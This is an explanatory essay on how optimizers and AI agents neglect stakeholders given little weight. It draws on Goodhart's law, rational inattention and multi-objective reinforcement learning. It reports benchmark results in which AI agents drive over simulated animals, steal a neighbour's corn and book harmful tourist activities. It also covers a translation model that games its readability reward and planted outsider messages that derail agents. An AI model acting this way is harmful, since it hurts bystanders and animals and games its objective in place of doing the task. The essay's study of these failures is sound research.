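Well-being is 5 under equal weights, about 0.58 when its weight is 0.1, and about 0.06 when its weight is 0.01. A small weight still produces some well-being because the constraint is curved. Near zero, raising well-being adds almost nothing to the sum of squares, so going from 0 to 0.58 lowers each of the other attributes by less than 0.01. If the platform instead had to keep the plain sum of the attributes below 20, the result would be a corner solution, with no well-being at any weight below 1.

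With the curved constraint, the small weight keeps the community's well-being from falling to zero, but that well-being still drops from 7 to 0.58, a loss of more than 90 percent.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that value everything their designers value but may trade those things off at different rates. It proves that, when the range of feasible states is bounded, some such agent will reduce overall value to a given level if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is that bad. In its example, an AI system runs a restaurant and cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction. For some objective that increases with both, the best plan is to serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

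That objective need not be a weighted sum. On a circular constraint like the recommender's, a weighted sum with any positive weight on satisfaction would stop short of zero. But an objective that counts the square of satisfaction, at a small enough weight, would drive satisfaction to zero, because the first unit of it adds almost nothing to the objective. An interest can therefore always count in an objective's favour and still end up with nothing. Cross and colleagues stress that they prove only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They also note that the agent ends at a Pareto-optimal state, although that alone wouldn't protect the village.

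### Choosing the best of many options

Many optimizers generate a list of candidates and keep the best one, as a firm does when it compares business plans. A simple model shows how the length of the list affects a stakeholder with little weight. It is a worked illustration and doesn't come from a published study.

Each of N options has two scores. The stakeholder score measures how good the option is for the stakeholder, and the main score covers everything else in the objective. Both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between them is r. The optimizer picks the option with the highest value of

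main score + w × stakeholder score

The stakeholder's expected score is then

(r + w) / √(1 + 2rw + w²) × (expected maximum of N standard normal draws)

The fraction is the correlation between the stakeholder's score and the combined score the optimizer maximizes. The expected maximum is about 1.5 for 10 draws, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. If the interests conflict mildly (r = −0.2), the stakeholder can expect the following scores, where 0 is the average for a randomly picked option.

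| Stakeholder's weight | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 | −0.65 | −0.97 |
| 0.05 | −0.23 | −0.49 | −0.74 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.42 |

More search benefits the stakeholder if their weight exceeds the strength of the conflict, which is 0.2 here, and harms them if it is lower. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of options. At a weight of 0.05, the stakeholder does worse than average in about 69 percent of choices among 1,000 options and 77 percent of choices among a million. When the interests don't conflict (r is zero or positive), the stakeholder gains from more search at any positive weight.

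The harm comes close to neglect, because the optimizer could avoid it with very little loss to its other goals. With a million options, raising the stakeholder's weight from 0.05 to 0.2 lifts their expected score from −0.74 to 0 and lowers the main score only from 4.86 to 4.77.

The weight w in this model is relative to how much each score varies between options. If the options differ far more in profit than in their effects on the village, a seemingly large weight on the village may correspond to a tiny w. The model also assumes that r stays the same as the list of options grows. A planner that learns to drain aquifers gains a new kind of option, for which the conflict may be much stronger.

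### When extreme scores dominate

The normal distribution produces few extreme values, and the results change if some options have enormous scores. Research on Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, covers this case. Researchers usually model the measure as the sum of a true goal and a discrepancy, then study what happens to the goal among the options that score highest on the measure. The same mathematics applies to an outweighed stakeholder if the "goal" is the stakeholder's weighted interest and the "discrepancy" is everything else in the objective.

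In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study a goal and a discrepancy that are normally distributed and correlated. They call the outcome benign because the goal keeps rising as selection gets stricter, but they assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Their result can be read as having the same form as the selection model, where this assumption means that the stakeholder's weight is above 1. At such a weight, no conflict is strong enough to make the stakeholder's expected score negative. A stakeholder with a small weight doesn't meet the assumption, so the benign result may not hold for them.

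A distribution has a heavy tail if it occasionally produces values far beyond the typical range. Suppose the main score has a heavy tail, the stakeholder's score doesn't, and the two are independent. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the equivalent problem for AI systems trained on an imperfect reward, using a model in which the optimizer accepts only options whose reward is above some bar. If the errors in the reward have light enough tails, the expected value of the true goal grows without limit as the bar rises. If the errors have heavy tails, it returns to its ordinary average, because the options that clear a very high bar do so through one huge error unrelated to the goal. The main score corresponds to the error and the stakeholder's score to the goal, so under the theorem's conditions, intense search eventually removes the benefit of any fixed weight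 the stakeholder has, even a large one.

A stakeholder can fare much worse if its score is related to the score for the rest of the objective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal has its heaviest tail where the goal is worst. Maximizing the measure then makes the goal infinitely bad. The average discrepancy is zero at every level of the goal, so the discrepancy and the goal are uncorrelated. A designer who checked the correlation across ordinary options would find no conflict between the stakeholder and the rest of the objective, because the conflict exists only among the rare options with the largest gains, which a powerful optimizer picks.

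Greater optimizing power can also help a stakeholder with little weight. In the classification that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses, optimization stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy. So if a few rare plans would transform life in the village, and no plan would do anything comparable for the city, enough search will favour the village even if its weight is small.

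There is little evidence about which case is typical. Kwa and colleagues ran tens of thousands of random or model-written texts through two open-source reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The distributions of scores were mostly consistent with light tails. That is mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that errors and goals aren't independent in practice, and heavy tails are common elsewhere. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose test underestimates how much users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the test score and users' real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The version with the best test score produced 986 points of real satisfaction, while the best version produced 56,539.

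### Limiting side effects and search

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse one remedy, which is to forbid the agent to change any attribute the proxy omits. If the proxy agrees with true utility as long as those attributes stay fixed, every gain on the proxy is a real gain. This would protect a stakeholder with little weight better than most alternatives, since the protection doesn't depend on the weight. But it would also preserve existing shortages, so a village that has only 2 of the 5 units it needs would stay at 2.

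The agent also has to know what to leave alone. Nobody can list everything that matters, so researchers have tried to penalize changes to the world in general. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recount, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 penalizing an agent heavily according to how far the likely states of the world diverge from what they would have been without the agent. Such a penalty may do little for a small stakeholder. If it measures total change, the loss of one village adds little to the total, and a large enough gain elsewhere could still outweigh that loss.

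Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter describes a related aim, Alex Turner's "non-obstruction". An AI system meets it if turning the system on doesn't make any goal within some range harder to achieve. This would protect the village equally well whatever its weight, as long as someone had included the village's goals in the range. Shah considers the aim useful if the danger comes from AI systems that maximize the wrong function, but he doubts this is a good model of how AI systems will behave by default.

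Another approach is to limit how hard the system searches. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* recommends designs such as quantilizers, which choose at random from the top few percent of options instead of taking the best. In the selection model with r = −0.2 and w = 0.05, a random choice from the top 1 percent gives the stakeholder an expected score of about −0.40, however long the list, compared with −0.74 from taking the best of a million. But it also lowers the main score from 4.86 to about 2.7, whereas raising the stakeholder's weight to 0.2 would remove the harm and lower the main score by 0.09. Limiting search makes more sense when nobody knows which interests the objective omits or undervalues.

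*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues for limits on capability by comparing two robots. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The other is superintelligent and maximizes an arbitrary function of its camera images, and it might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

### Updating the objective

Designers can also replace the proxy as conditions change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the human inspects the world at regular intervals and either supplies a new proxy or switches the agent off. Regular inspection isn't enough on its own, because an agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the safest policy with such an agent is to switch it off at once. They therefore assume an efficient agent, which takes resources from omitted attributes only when it uses them to raise the proxy.

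Their Theorem 3 shows which attributes the human should include in the proxy. The sensitivity of an attribute is the extra utility from a small increase in it, divided by the extra resources that the increase takes. If the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, and values them as the human does, then any gain an efficient agent makes on the proxy is also a gain in true utility, as long as the world stays close to its starting point. This is because the agent moves resources from where they do less good to where they do more. By updating the proxy often enough, the human can make many such improvements in a row.

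In the recommender example, the rule works perfectly when all four attributes count equally. When the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, revenue and engagement are the most sensitive, so the proxy includes them. The platform shifts resources toward them until all four attributes reach 5. The sensitivities are then equal, and the human should stop.

The procedure works much less well for a stakeholder with little weight, because a small weight directly lowers sensitivity. Suppose the designers' own utility gives community well-being a weight of 0.1, and the proxy has room for three attributes. Well-being ranks last in sensitivity, so the proxy omits it. An efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute, so well-being can only fall or stay the same. Its sensitivity rises as it falls, but doesn't match that of the other attributes until well-being is at about a tenth of their level, or roughly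 0.58. The procedure therefore gives the same result as the weighted sum.

A survival threshold makes this worse. Once the village has fewer than 5 units of water, one more unit may do it no good, so its sensitivity is zero and a "most sensitive first" rule never restores its supply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantees don't cover this case, because they assume that each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

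They also combine the two remedies. The human puts the most sensitive and the least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the agent holds everything else fixed. Repeating this leads to the best possible state by the human's standards. A stakeholder with little weight would now often appear in the proxy, but mainly as a source of resources for the agent to give to others.

Neth doubts that people could carry out these procedures. They would have to measure every attribute and how much each one matters in every state, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He considers a more modest rule of stopping when things start getting worse overall and then looking for a better proxy. People may notice too late, since some harms are delayed. The rule can also fail the village, because the city's steady gains can keep the overall total rising until the wells are dry.

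## When an interest is too small to be noticed

So far the planner has considered the village in every decision, even when the village's weight was too small to change the result. But considering an interest takes time and computation, and when both are limited, a planner can sometimes do better on its own objective by never considering the village.

Economists call this behaviour rational inattention. The theory starts from the premise that people can't process all the information available to them but can choose which pieces to attend to (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, *Rational Inattention*, 2021).

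### The cut-off rule

*A Sparsity-Based Model of Bounded Rationality* (Gabaix, 2014) gives an explicit rule for what such an agent ignores. Thousands of facts might bear on a decision, and the agent replaces most of them with default values, usually their averages. It gives each fact an attention level between 0 and 1, where 0 means relying on the default and 1 means using the true value. The agent sets these levels by weighing a penalty of κ per unit of attention against the expected loss from acting on a simplified picture. It then takes the action that looks best in that picture.

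Suppose the planner sets one number, the daily release from a dam. The city, some farms and the village each want a particular release, and each group's loss is half the square of the gap between the release it wants and the actual one. The planner weights these losses by 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03, so the best release is the weighted average of what the three groups want. What each group wants varies independently, typically by 100 units. If the village wants 100 more units than usual, a fully attentive planner releases 3 more.

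Call those 3 units the village's typical effect on the decision. The first bit of attention to an interest reduces the expected loss at a rate equal to the square of its typical effect, and further attention helps less and less. The planner therefore chooses

attention = 1 − κ / (typical effect)²

or zero if this is negative. An interest drops out entirely when its typical effect is no larger than √κ. If κ is 100, the cut-off is 10 units.

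| | City | Farms | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Response to a 100-unit change, full attention | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Attention under the cut-off rule | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Response under the cut-off rule | 78.8 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Response if the planner dampens everything by a tenth | 72 | 15.3 | 2.7 |

The farms lose about a third of their influence and the village loses all of its influence. Ignoring the village is sensible by the planner's own standards, because full attention would improve the score by an average of 4.5 points a day but carry a penalty of 100. However, the planner sets its attention according to how much the village's wish usually varies, before it observes what the village wants that day. If a drought makes the village want 2,000 extra units, the planner releases no extra units, whereas with full attention it would release 60.

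The last row of the table follows an older model from *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003), which assumes that actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of limited capacity. Gabaix points out that, in a problem like this one, the pure version of Sims's model dampens every response by the same proportion, so the village keeps its small share of influence.

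The exact zero also depends on how the cost of attention rises. If the cost grows with the square of attention, the village gets an attention level of about 0.04 and a response of 0.13 units. Gabaix prefers a linear cost because it is the only one in the family he considers that produces both exact zeros and smooth reactions. He acknowledges that no specific experiment supports the exact form. His model is stronger evidence that small interests get disproportionately little attention than that they get none.

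A planner can also neglect an interest that it would protect if it knew of the danger. Suppose one plan in a hundred would dry out the village's wells. Saving the wells is worth 10 points to the planner after weighting, and changing the plan loses it 5, so a planner that knew of the danger would change the plan for a net gain of 5 points. But only one check in a hundred finds the danger, so checking a plan gains an average of only 0.05 points. If each check uses up 0.1 points, the planner never checks, and it carries out the plan that dries out the wells.

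### Whether cheaper attention helps

A more capable optimizer can presumably examine each interest with less effort, which lowers the cut-off. If κ falls from 100 to 1, the cut-off falls from 10 units to 1. The village then gets an attention level of 0.89 and nearly all of its 3 units. If κ reaches zero, Gabaix's agent becomes the fully rational agent of ordinary economics. In the wells example, the planner starts checking once a check uses less than 0.05 points. If nothing else changes, greater capability therefore removes this kind of neglect.

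Ajmani and colleagues observe that as AI systems grow in scale, more people have an indirect stake in them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* estimates the expected harm from an agent's action by multiplying the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act, and how far the error spreads. It then sums the result over every party the action reaches.

Under the cut-off rule, growing reach could cancel the gain from easier attention. Suppose the dam serves five villages, each with a weight of 0.2 and a typical effect of 20 units. With κ at 100, the cut-off is 10 units, so the planner notices all five. Now suppose attention becomes easier and κ falls to 1, but the dam serves 500 villages, each with a weight of 0.002. The cut-off falls to 1 unit, but each village's typical effect falls to 0.2, so the planner notices none of them. Because the cut-off is the square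 root of κ, dividing κ by 100 lets the planner keep track of only 10 times as many equal parties.

This result assumes that the planner has to consider the villages one by one. A single gauge that reported their average wish would have a typical effect of about 4.5 units, well above the cut-off. Gabaix's agent does react differently to the same facts when they are presented differently. For example, it overestimates real wage growth when it sees wages and inflation separately, but not when it sees a figure already adjusted for inflation. However, someone would have to build the gauge, and an average wouldn't show which village had run out of water.

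Faster computing may also fail to lower κ, which measures how many points of its own score the optimizer gives up by attending to an interest. Those points include whatever else the same computation could have achieved. If a new processor makes the planner 100 times faster both at checking on villages and at finding profitable uses for water, each check still loses it as many points as before. An objective that rewards speed has a similar effect, because every pause lowers the score.

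Early simplifications can also outlast the shortage that justified them. Gabaix suggests thinking of attention as a policy that the agent fixes in advance and applies to many situations. A later system that inherits the policy may never look at what its predecessor left out, even if it has plenty of computing power. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe something similar in AI assistants in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. Older conversational systems modelled an exchange between one person and one machine, and the standard format for today's chat models still represents human input through a single "user" role. They cite an application that developers had designed for one person on one computer. When it ran on a shared server, two people's sessions shared a store of temporary data that didn't distinguish between them.

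### Failing to notice and not caring

Making a harm easier to check for protects an interest only if the optimizer would change its plan once it knew about the harm. If changing the plan loses 20 points and saving the wells gains 10, the planner will dry out the wells no matter how easy the check is. One way to find out whether an interest was overlooked or outweighed is to tell the optimizer about the harm and see whether its choice changes.

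Two benchmarks from 2026 test AI agents on either side of this distinction, with animals as the affected party. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when nothing draws their attention to the harm. A customer might ask enthusiastically for an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent chooses from six to eight options, with a bullfight as the best match. On average, 65 percent of the options involve no exploitation of animals, so an agent picking at random would choose one of these about 65 percent of the time. Of the ten models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 did so 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine did so between 19 and 40 percent of the time.

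Random picking is a poor baseline here because the scenarios were designed so that the harmful option best matched the request, and nobody has yet measured what human travel agents would book. The differences between scenarios are more informative. The models avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83 percent of the time and a marine park in Orlando 1 percent of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they avoided the harmful option more often when a larger share of news, web searches and encyclopedia text about the activity concerned animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58). The agents may consider a harm mainly when their training data has linked it to the activity, although 13 scenarios is a small sample.

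When the system prompt described the agent's employer as a company that cares about people, animals and places, harmless bookings rose by 17 to 77 percentage points. This doesn't show why the models had booked the bullfights, because such a prompt both mentions animals and indicates that they matter.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) removes most of the doubt about whether models notice the animals they could harm. Nine models drove tractors in a simulated harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the route, the game named it and let the model either drive over it with no fuel penalty or swerve, which usually used 2 units of fuel out of about 200. Hitting a rock used 10 units, and every model avoided at least 99 percent of the rocks, so they could take fuel penalties into account.

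When the instructions listed morality as one of three scored goals, the share of encounters in which a model drove over the animal ranged from 0.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 98.8 percent for GPT-4o mini. When the instructions didn't mention morality, all six reasoning models with comparable results drove over the animal in at least 84 percent of encounters. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 noticed the animal but gave its life no weight in their reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 had called a pig a living creature under the first instructions, but now described it as "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, found no penalty for hitting them, and drove on.

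The experiment also varied whether two of the models could reason before answering. The table gives the share of encounters in which these models drove over the animal.

| | Morality mentioned, reasoning on | Morality mentioned, reasoning off | No mention, reasoning on | No mention, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 94.3% | 98.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 60.9% | 91.0% | 98.3% |

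Reasoning made a large difference when the instructions gave a reason to consider the animal, and almost none otherwise. This fits the idea that making an interest easier to notice helps only if the interest already has some weight. The match isn't exact, because the prompt always named the animal. Without reasoning, the models seem to have failed to connect the animal with the goal of behaving morally.

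More reasoning had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 5 ran over 20 percent of animals at its lowest reasoning setting and 10 percent at its highest, while Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at 0.6 percent at every setting. Across models, neither the amount of reasoning nor general capability predicted how many animals a model spared, although the two models without a reasoning mode did worst.

Some models drove over more animals when swerving used more fuel, as an optimizer that gave animals a small weight would. Sonnet 5 drove over 17 percent of animals when swerving used 1 unit of fuel and 39 percent when it used 8. But in about a fifth of encounters swerving used no fuel, and some models still drove over animals in those. An optimizer that gave an animal's life any weight, and took that weight into account, would always swerve when doing so used no fuel.

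The game also included a human neighbour whose corn the tractors could steal. Every model stole some, and mentioning morality didn't significantly change how much. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the game presented the choices. It stopped the tractor with a question about each animal, but listed the neighbour's corn among the available targets without comment. So an agent instructed to act morally may apply that instruction mainly when it is interrupted and asked about a choice.

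The benchmark's instructions included four lines about driving left over from an earlier version of the game, one of which stated that flattening things was free. Removing the four lines cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 39 percent to about 4 percent and Sonnet 5's from 18 percent to about 3 percent. Adding text of the same length about the weather and other irrelevant topics had no such effect, so the length of the instructions wasn't the cause.

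### People outside the conversation

There is less research on how AI assistants affect human third parties. Chen and colleagues searched five research databases for work published from 2022 to September 2026 on assistants that serve one user but come to involve other people. They found 3,470 distinct records, plus 10 papers through citations and Google Scholar, and kept 58 studies. These contained 118 "risk instances", each a traceable case in which an assistant's involvement of another person led to a harm or could lead to one. The studies' own evidence supports 94 of these instances, and the other 24 rest on argument.

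Other people became involved in five ways. In three of them, they were also users: several people shared an assistant, one person's assistant dealt with someone else on its user's behalf, or separate accounts relied on the same memory or servers. The other two involved people who weren't using the assistant. An assistant with access to someone's email might piece together sensitive facts about that person's friends, and one with a microphone or camera might record whoever is nearby.

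In their review, Chen and colleagues assigned 123 roles to affected people, and only 23 of those roles (19 percent) involved someone who wasn't directly taking part. That share reflects what researchers chose to study, not how much of the harm falls on such people. The review also can't measure how often assistants harm anyone, because it included only studies that showed a risk and excluded 65 papers at the last stage for lacking one. It counted people who weren't taking part only if they entered the assistant's "operational context", for example through their speech or personal data. That might leave out a worker endangered by a faulty purchase, or a rival seller who loses a sale because of it.

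Most remedies are untested. Researchers had implemented or tested responses to 32 of the 118 risks, had only proposed responses to another 70, and had recorded none for the remaining 16. The tested measures for bystanders include cropping camera images and filtering out incidental voices. Visible recording signals and ways to opt out are still proposals.

An assistant's advice can also affect an absent person. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a personal conflict with an AI model. Those who got a flattering model were less willing afterwards to repair the relationship. In an exploratory analysis, flattering models were less likely to prompt users to consider the other person's point of view, which may explain the result. If so, the user leaves the other person's interest out of the decision, as the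 assistant did.

Outsiders who address an agent directly can have too much influence. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted messages from other people in the records that agents read while working. In one example, a user has chosen a new password and an acquaintance emails to ask for a different one. Across 16 models, such messages made agents fail an average of 42 percent of the tasks they had completed without them. But an agent that follows an outsider's instruction isn't necessarily weighing that person's interests, and people who don't know the agent exists can't send it messages.

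Developers' rules for resolving conflicting instructions, such as OpenAI's chain of command, don't protect such a person either, because a bystander gives no instructions. Any protection has to come from other requirements in the developers' policies. Government frameworks recognize bystanders more explicitly. Chen and colleagues note that the EU AI Act requires an assessment of which groups certain high-risk uses are likely to affect. This recognition is harder to put into practice, and guidance for wearable AI devices may rely on the wearer to warn people nearby.

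## Setting weights in multi-objective reinforcement learning

Developers who want an AI system to respect a bystander can reward it for doing so during training, but they must then decide how much weight to give that reward relative to the others. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually improves its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that there is usually no single best behaviour when objectives conflict, as speed and safety can in a self-driving car. Researchers therefore look for the Pareto front, the set of all policies that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another.

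The agent can follow only one policy at a time, and developers usually select it by using an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to maximize a weighted sum of the rewards. Any formula that turns several rewards into one number is called a scalarization.

### Why the outcome jumps

Suppose an agent can learn three policies, which serve a main objective and a minor one to different degrees. The minor objective has weight w and the main objective has weight 1 − w.

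| Policy | Main objective | Minor objective | Weighted sum | Values of w at which the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10w | below 1/7 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 9 − 3w | 1/7 to 4/7 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 5 + 4w | above 4/7 |

The minor objective scores 0 at every weight w below 1/7, so raising w from 0.01 to 0.14 has no effect, but raising it from 0.14 to 0.15 increases the score to 6. With diminishing returns and a divisible budget, a small weight could still result in a small share, but here the agent has only three policies to choose from, and none gives the minor objective a small share. The outcome at w = 0.14 is also close to neglect, because policy B would give the minor objective 6 points and lower the main objective's score only from 10 to 9.

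A standard test problem called Deep Sea Treasure has the same kind of jump. A submarine loses a point for each move, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Nguyen, 2018) uses a version in which the best policies collect a treasure worth 1 in three moves, 26.25 in five moves, or 100 in seven. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the agent switches from the treasure worth 1 to the one worth 100 when treasure's share of the total weight rises above about 3.9 percent, and no pair of positive weights leads it to the one worth 26.25.

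Nguyen's paper also contains an early case of an agent that did nothing. The agent had to drive a car out of a valley, but the engine was too weak to climb the slope directly, so the car first had to reverse up the opposite side. The agent lost a point for each time step, each forward acceleration and each backward acceleration, and every attempt ended within 100 steps. Nguyen tried six sets of weights. With three of them, the agent learned never to accelerate, which avoided both acceleration penalties.

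Nguyen attributed this to too low a weight on time. That weight was zero in all three runs, so strictly speaking they show what happens when an objective is missing. But a positive weight can have the same result. If escaping would save 40 time steps but require 60 penalized accelerations, an agent with a weight of u on each time step and 1 − u on each acceleration does better by staying put whenever u is below 0.6.

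Since many weights lead to the same policy, trying more weights may reveal few new options. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested this in Four-Room, a small grid world where an agent collects shapes of three kinds, each with its own reward. They trained the agent separately with 64 sets of weights, for 800,000 steps each. Training on the weighted sum of the rewards produced 14 distinct solutions, although the paper's summary table lists 12. Some of the 64 runs may have failed to learn a good policy, so the small number of solutions may not be entirely due to different weights sharing the same best policy. Still, a developer who adjusted the weights in this environment would often have ended up with the same solution.

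### Units, spread and difficulty

As with the village's water, the threshold of 1/7 depends on the unit of measurement. If the developer multiplies the minor reward by ten, policy B scores 60 on it instead of 6, and the agent prefers B to A once w exceeds 1/61. A weight of 0.05 is therefore too small to change the agent's choice in the old unit, but large enough to make it choose B in the new one.

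The same problem arises in language-model training when some rewards vary more than others. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and reinforces the answers that beat the group's average. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that rewards with more variance have more influence on this comparison. If two independent rewards both have a weight of 1 but have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are about 0.20 and 0.98.

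They then trained models to translate English, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. A small Llama model meant to write readable Japanese learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters. When it was trained to translate into Chinese, 68.7 percent of its outputs were not in Chinese, up from 14.7 percent before training. Dividing each reward by its own spread before adding them lowered the figure to 5.6 percent. A large explicit penalty for other languages lowered it to 1.2 percent under the original method.

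Dividing by the spread removes the arbitrary effect of units, but it doesn't determine how much an interest should count. For policies A, B and C, the minor objective then gets nothing until w reaches about 0.22, whatever the unit, which is worse for it than the original threshold of 1/7. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that treating all normalized rewards equally is a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest weighting them.

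Even with sensible units, an objective's weight may not predict its influence if one objective is much easier to achieve than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the answer under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The length reward was much easier to earn. When they lowered its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 and left the weight on correctness at 1, the share of overlong answers on a hard mathematics contest changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the length weight to 0.25.

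This result offers some support for the hopeful conjecture that an agent will incidentally satisfy an interest that is easy to satisfy. But even at the lowest setting, the length objective had a fifth of the total weight, far more than the village's thousandth.

Developers can also estimate weights from people's choices, but this may give an interest a weight they wouldn't endorse. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Williams (2024) scored language-model answers on twelve principles and fitted the weights to a dataset of human preferences. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight, because people tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. Keeping the principles separate at least made this visible, and a developer could have changed that weight without collecting new feedback.

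### A policy that no weight selects

Another policy, D, scores 9.4 on the main objective and 2 on the minor one. It is Pareto-optimal, since A scores lower on the minor objective and B and C score lower on the main one. But D doesn't have the highest weighted sum at any value of w. It comes closest at w = 1/7, where it scores 8.34 and A and B both score 8.57.

On a graph with the main score on one axis and the minor score on the other, the convex hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the policies. Maximizing a weighted sum always selects a point on the outer edge of this shape, so it never selects D, which lies inside the straight line from A to B. On that line, a policy with a minor score of 2 would have a main score of 9.67.

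The agent can reach the line by randomizing between A and B. If it follows A two-thirds of the time and B one-third of the time, it averages 9.67 on the main objective and 2 on the minor one, which is better than D. If it follows B 60 percent of the time and A the rest, it matches D's main score of 9.4 and averages 3.6 on the minor objective. So if only averages matter, nobody has a reason to choose D.

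Randomizing removes the gap in the Pareto front, but a weighted sum still can't select a particular mixture. At w = 1/7, policies A and B and all their mixtures tie, and at any other weight either A or B scores higher than every mixture. The developer needs another rule to specify an average of 2.

An average can also hide neglect. If the minor objective is a village's yearly water supply, the mixture that averages 2 leaves the village with nothing in two years out of three, whereas D supplies 2 every year. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2020), in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish between trying to do well on average over many attempts and trying to get a good result in each one. They give the example of a patient who goes through a medical treatment once and cares about that one outcome.

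Their main example is a spacecraft that must deliver cargo and return with the payment. On each leg, it can take a slow safe route, a faster route with a 90 percent chance of success, or an instant teleporter that works 85 percent of the time. The aim is to finish as quickly as possible with an overall success rate above 88 percent. The best fixed plan is to take the fast route out and the safe route back, which succeeds 90 percent of the time and takes 14.5 units of time on average. Like D, this plan lies off the convex hull. A ship that teleports out and takes the safe route back on 65 percent of trips, and takes the safe route both ways on the rest, succeeds slightly more often and takes only 13.2 units on average. Vamplew and colleagues caution that such variable behaviour may be unacceptable in many settings.

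Shah and Jeewa measured how many policies a weighted sum misses when the agent can't randomize in this way. In a version of Deep Sea Treasure with ten Pareto-optimal policies, 11 sets of weights produced only two of them, near opposite ends of the front. Pareto Q-learning, which learns many policies at once, found nine.

### Rules that use the scores differently

The table compares several other rules for choosing among the same policies. In the rules that use weights, the minor objective has a weight of 0.1. The last two columns show what happens if the agent becomes more capable and discovers policy E, which scores 20 on the main objective and 0 on the minor one.

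| Rule | Choice from A to D | Minor score | Choice once E is available | Minor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | A | 0 | E | 0 |
| Chebyshev | D | 2 | E | 0 |
| Max-min | B | 6 | B | 6 |
| Minimum of 5 for the minor objective | B | 6 | B | 6 |
| Strict priority, main objective first | A | 0 | E | 0 |
| Strict priority, minor objective first | C | 9 | C | 9 |

Chebyshev scalarization compares each policy with an ideal point that combines the best known score on every objective, here 10 and 9. It multiplies the policy's shortfall on each objective by that objective's weight, and selects the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The agent picks A when w is below 1/16, D between 1/16 and 1/8, B between 1/8 and 5/8, and C above 5/8. The minor objective therefore gets something at less than half the weight a weighted sum requires, and the agent can reach D without randomizing.

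This protection weakens when the ideal point moves. Policy E raises the ideal main score to 20, so every other policy has a large shortfall on the main objective, and the minor objective gets nothing until w exceeds 0.54. Chebyshev scalarization also doesn't guarantee a Pareto-optimal result. In Shah and Jeewa's experiments, it found three of the ten policies in Deep Sea Treasure, one more than the weighted sum. In Four-Room, its 64 runs produced 11 distinct solutions, fewer than the weighted sum produced. Those solutions were also worse overall by the paper's main measure of quality.

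The max-min rule picks B because B's lowest score, 6, is higher than any other policy's. E doesn't change this because its lowest score is 0. The rule uses no weights, but its choice still depends on the rewards' units, and in the opposite direction from a weighted sum. If the developer multiplies the minor reward by ten, the lowest scores of B and D become their scores on the main objective, 9 and 9.4. The agent then switches to D, which cuts the minor objective's real benefit by two-thirds.

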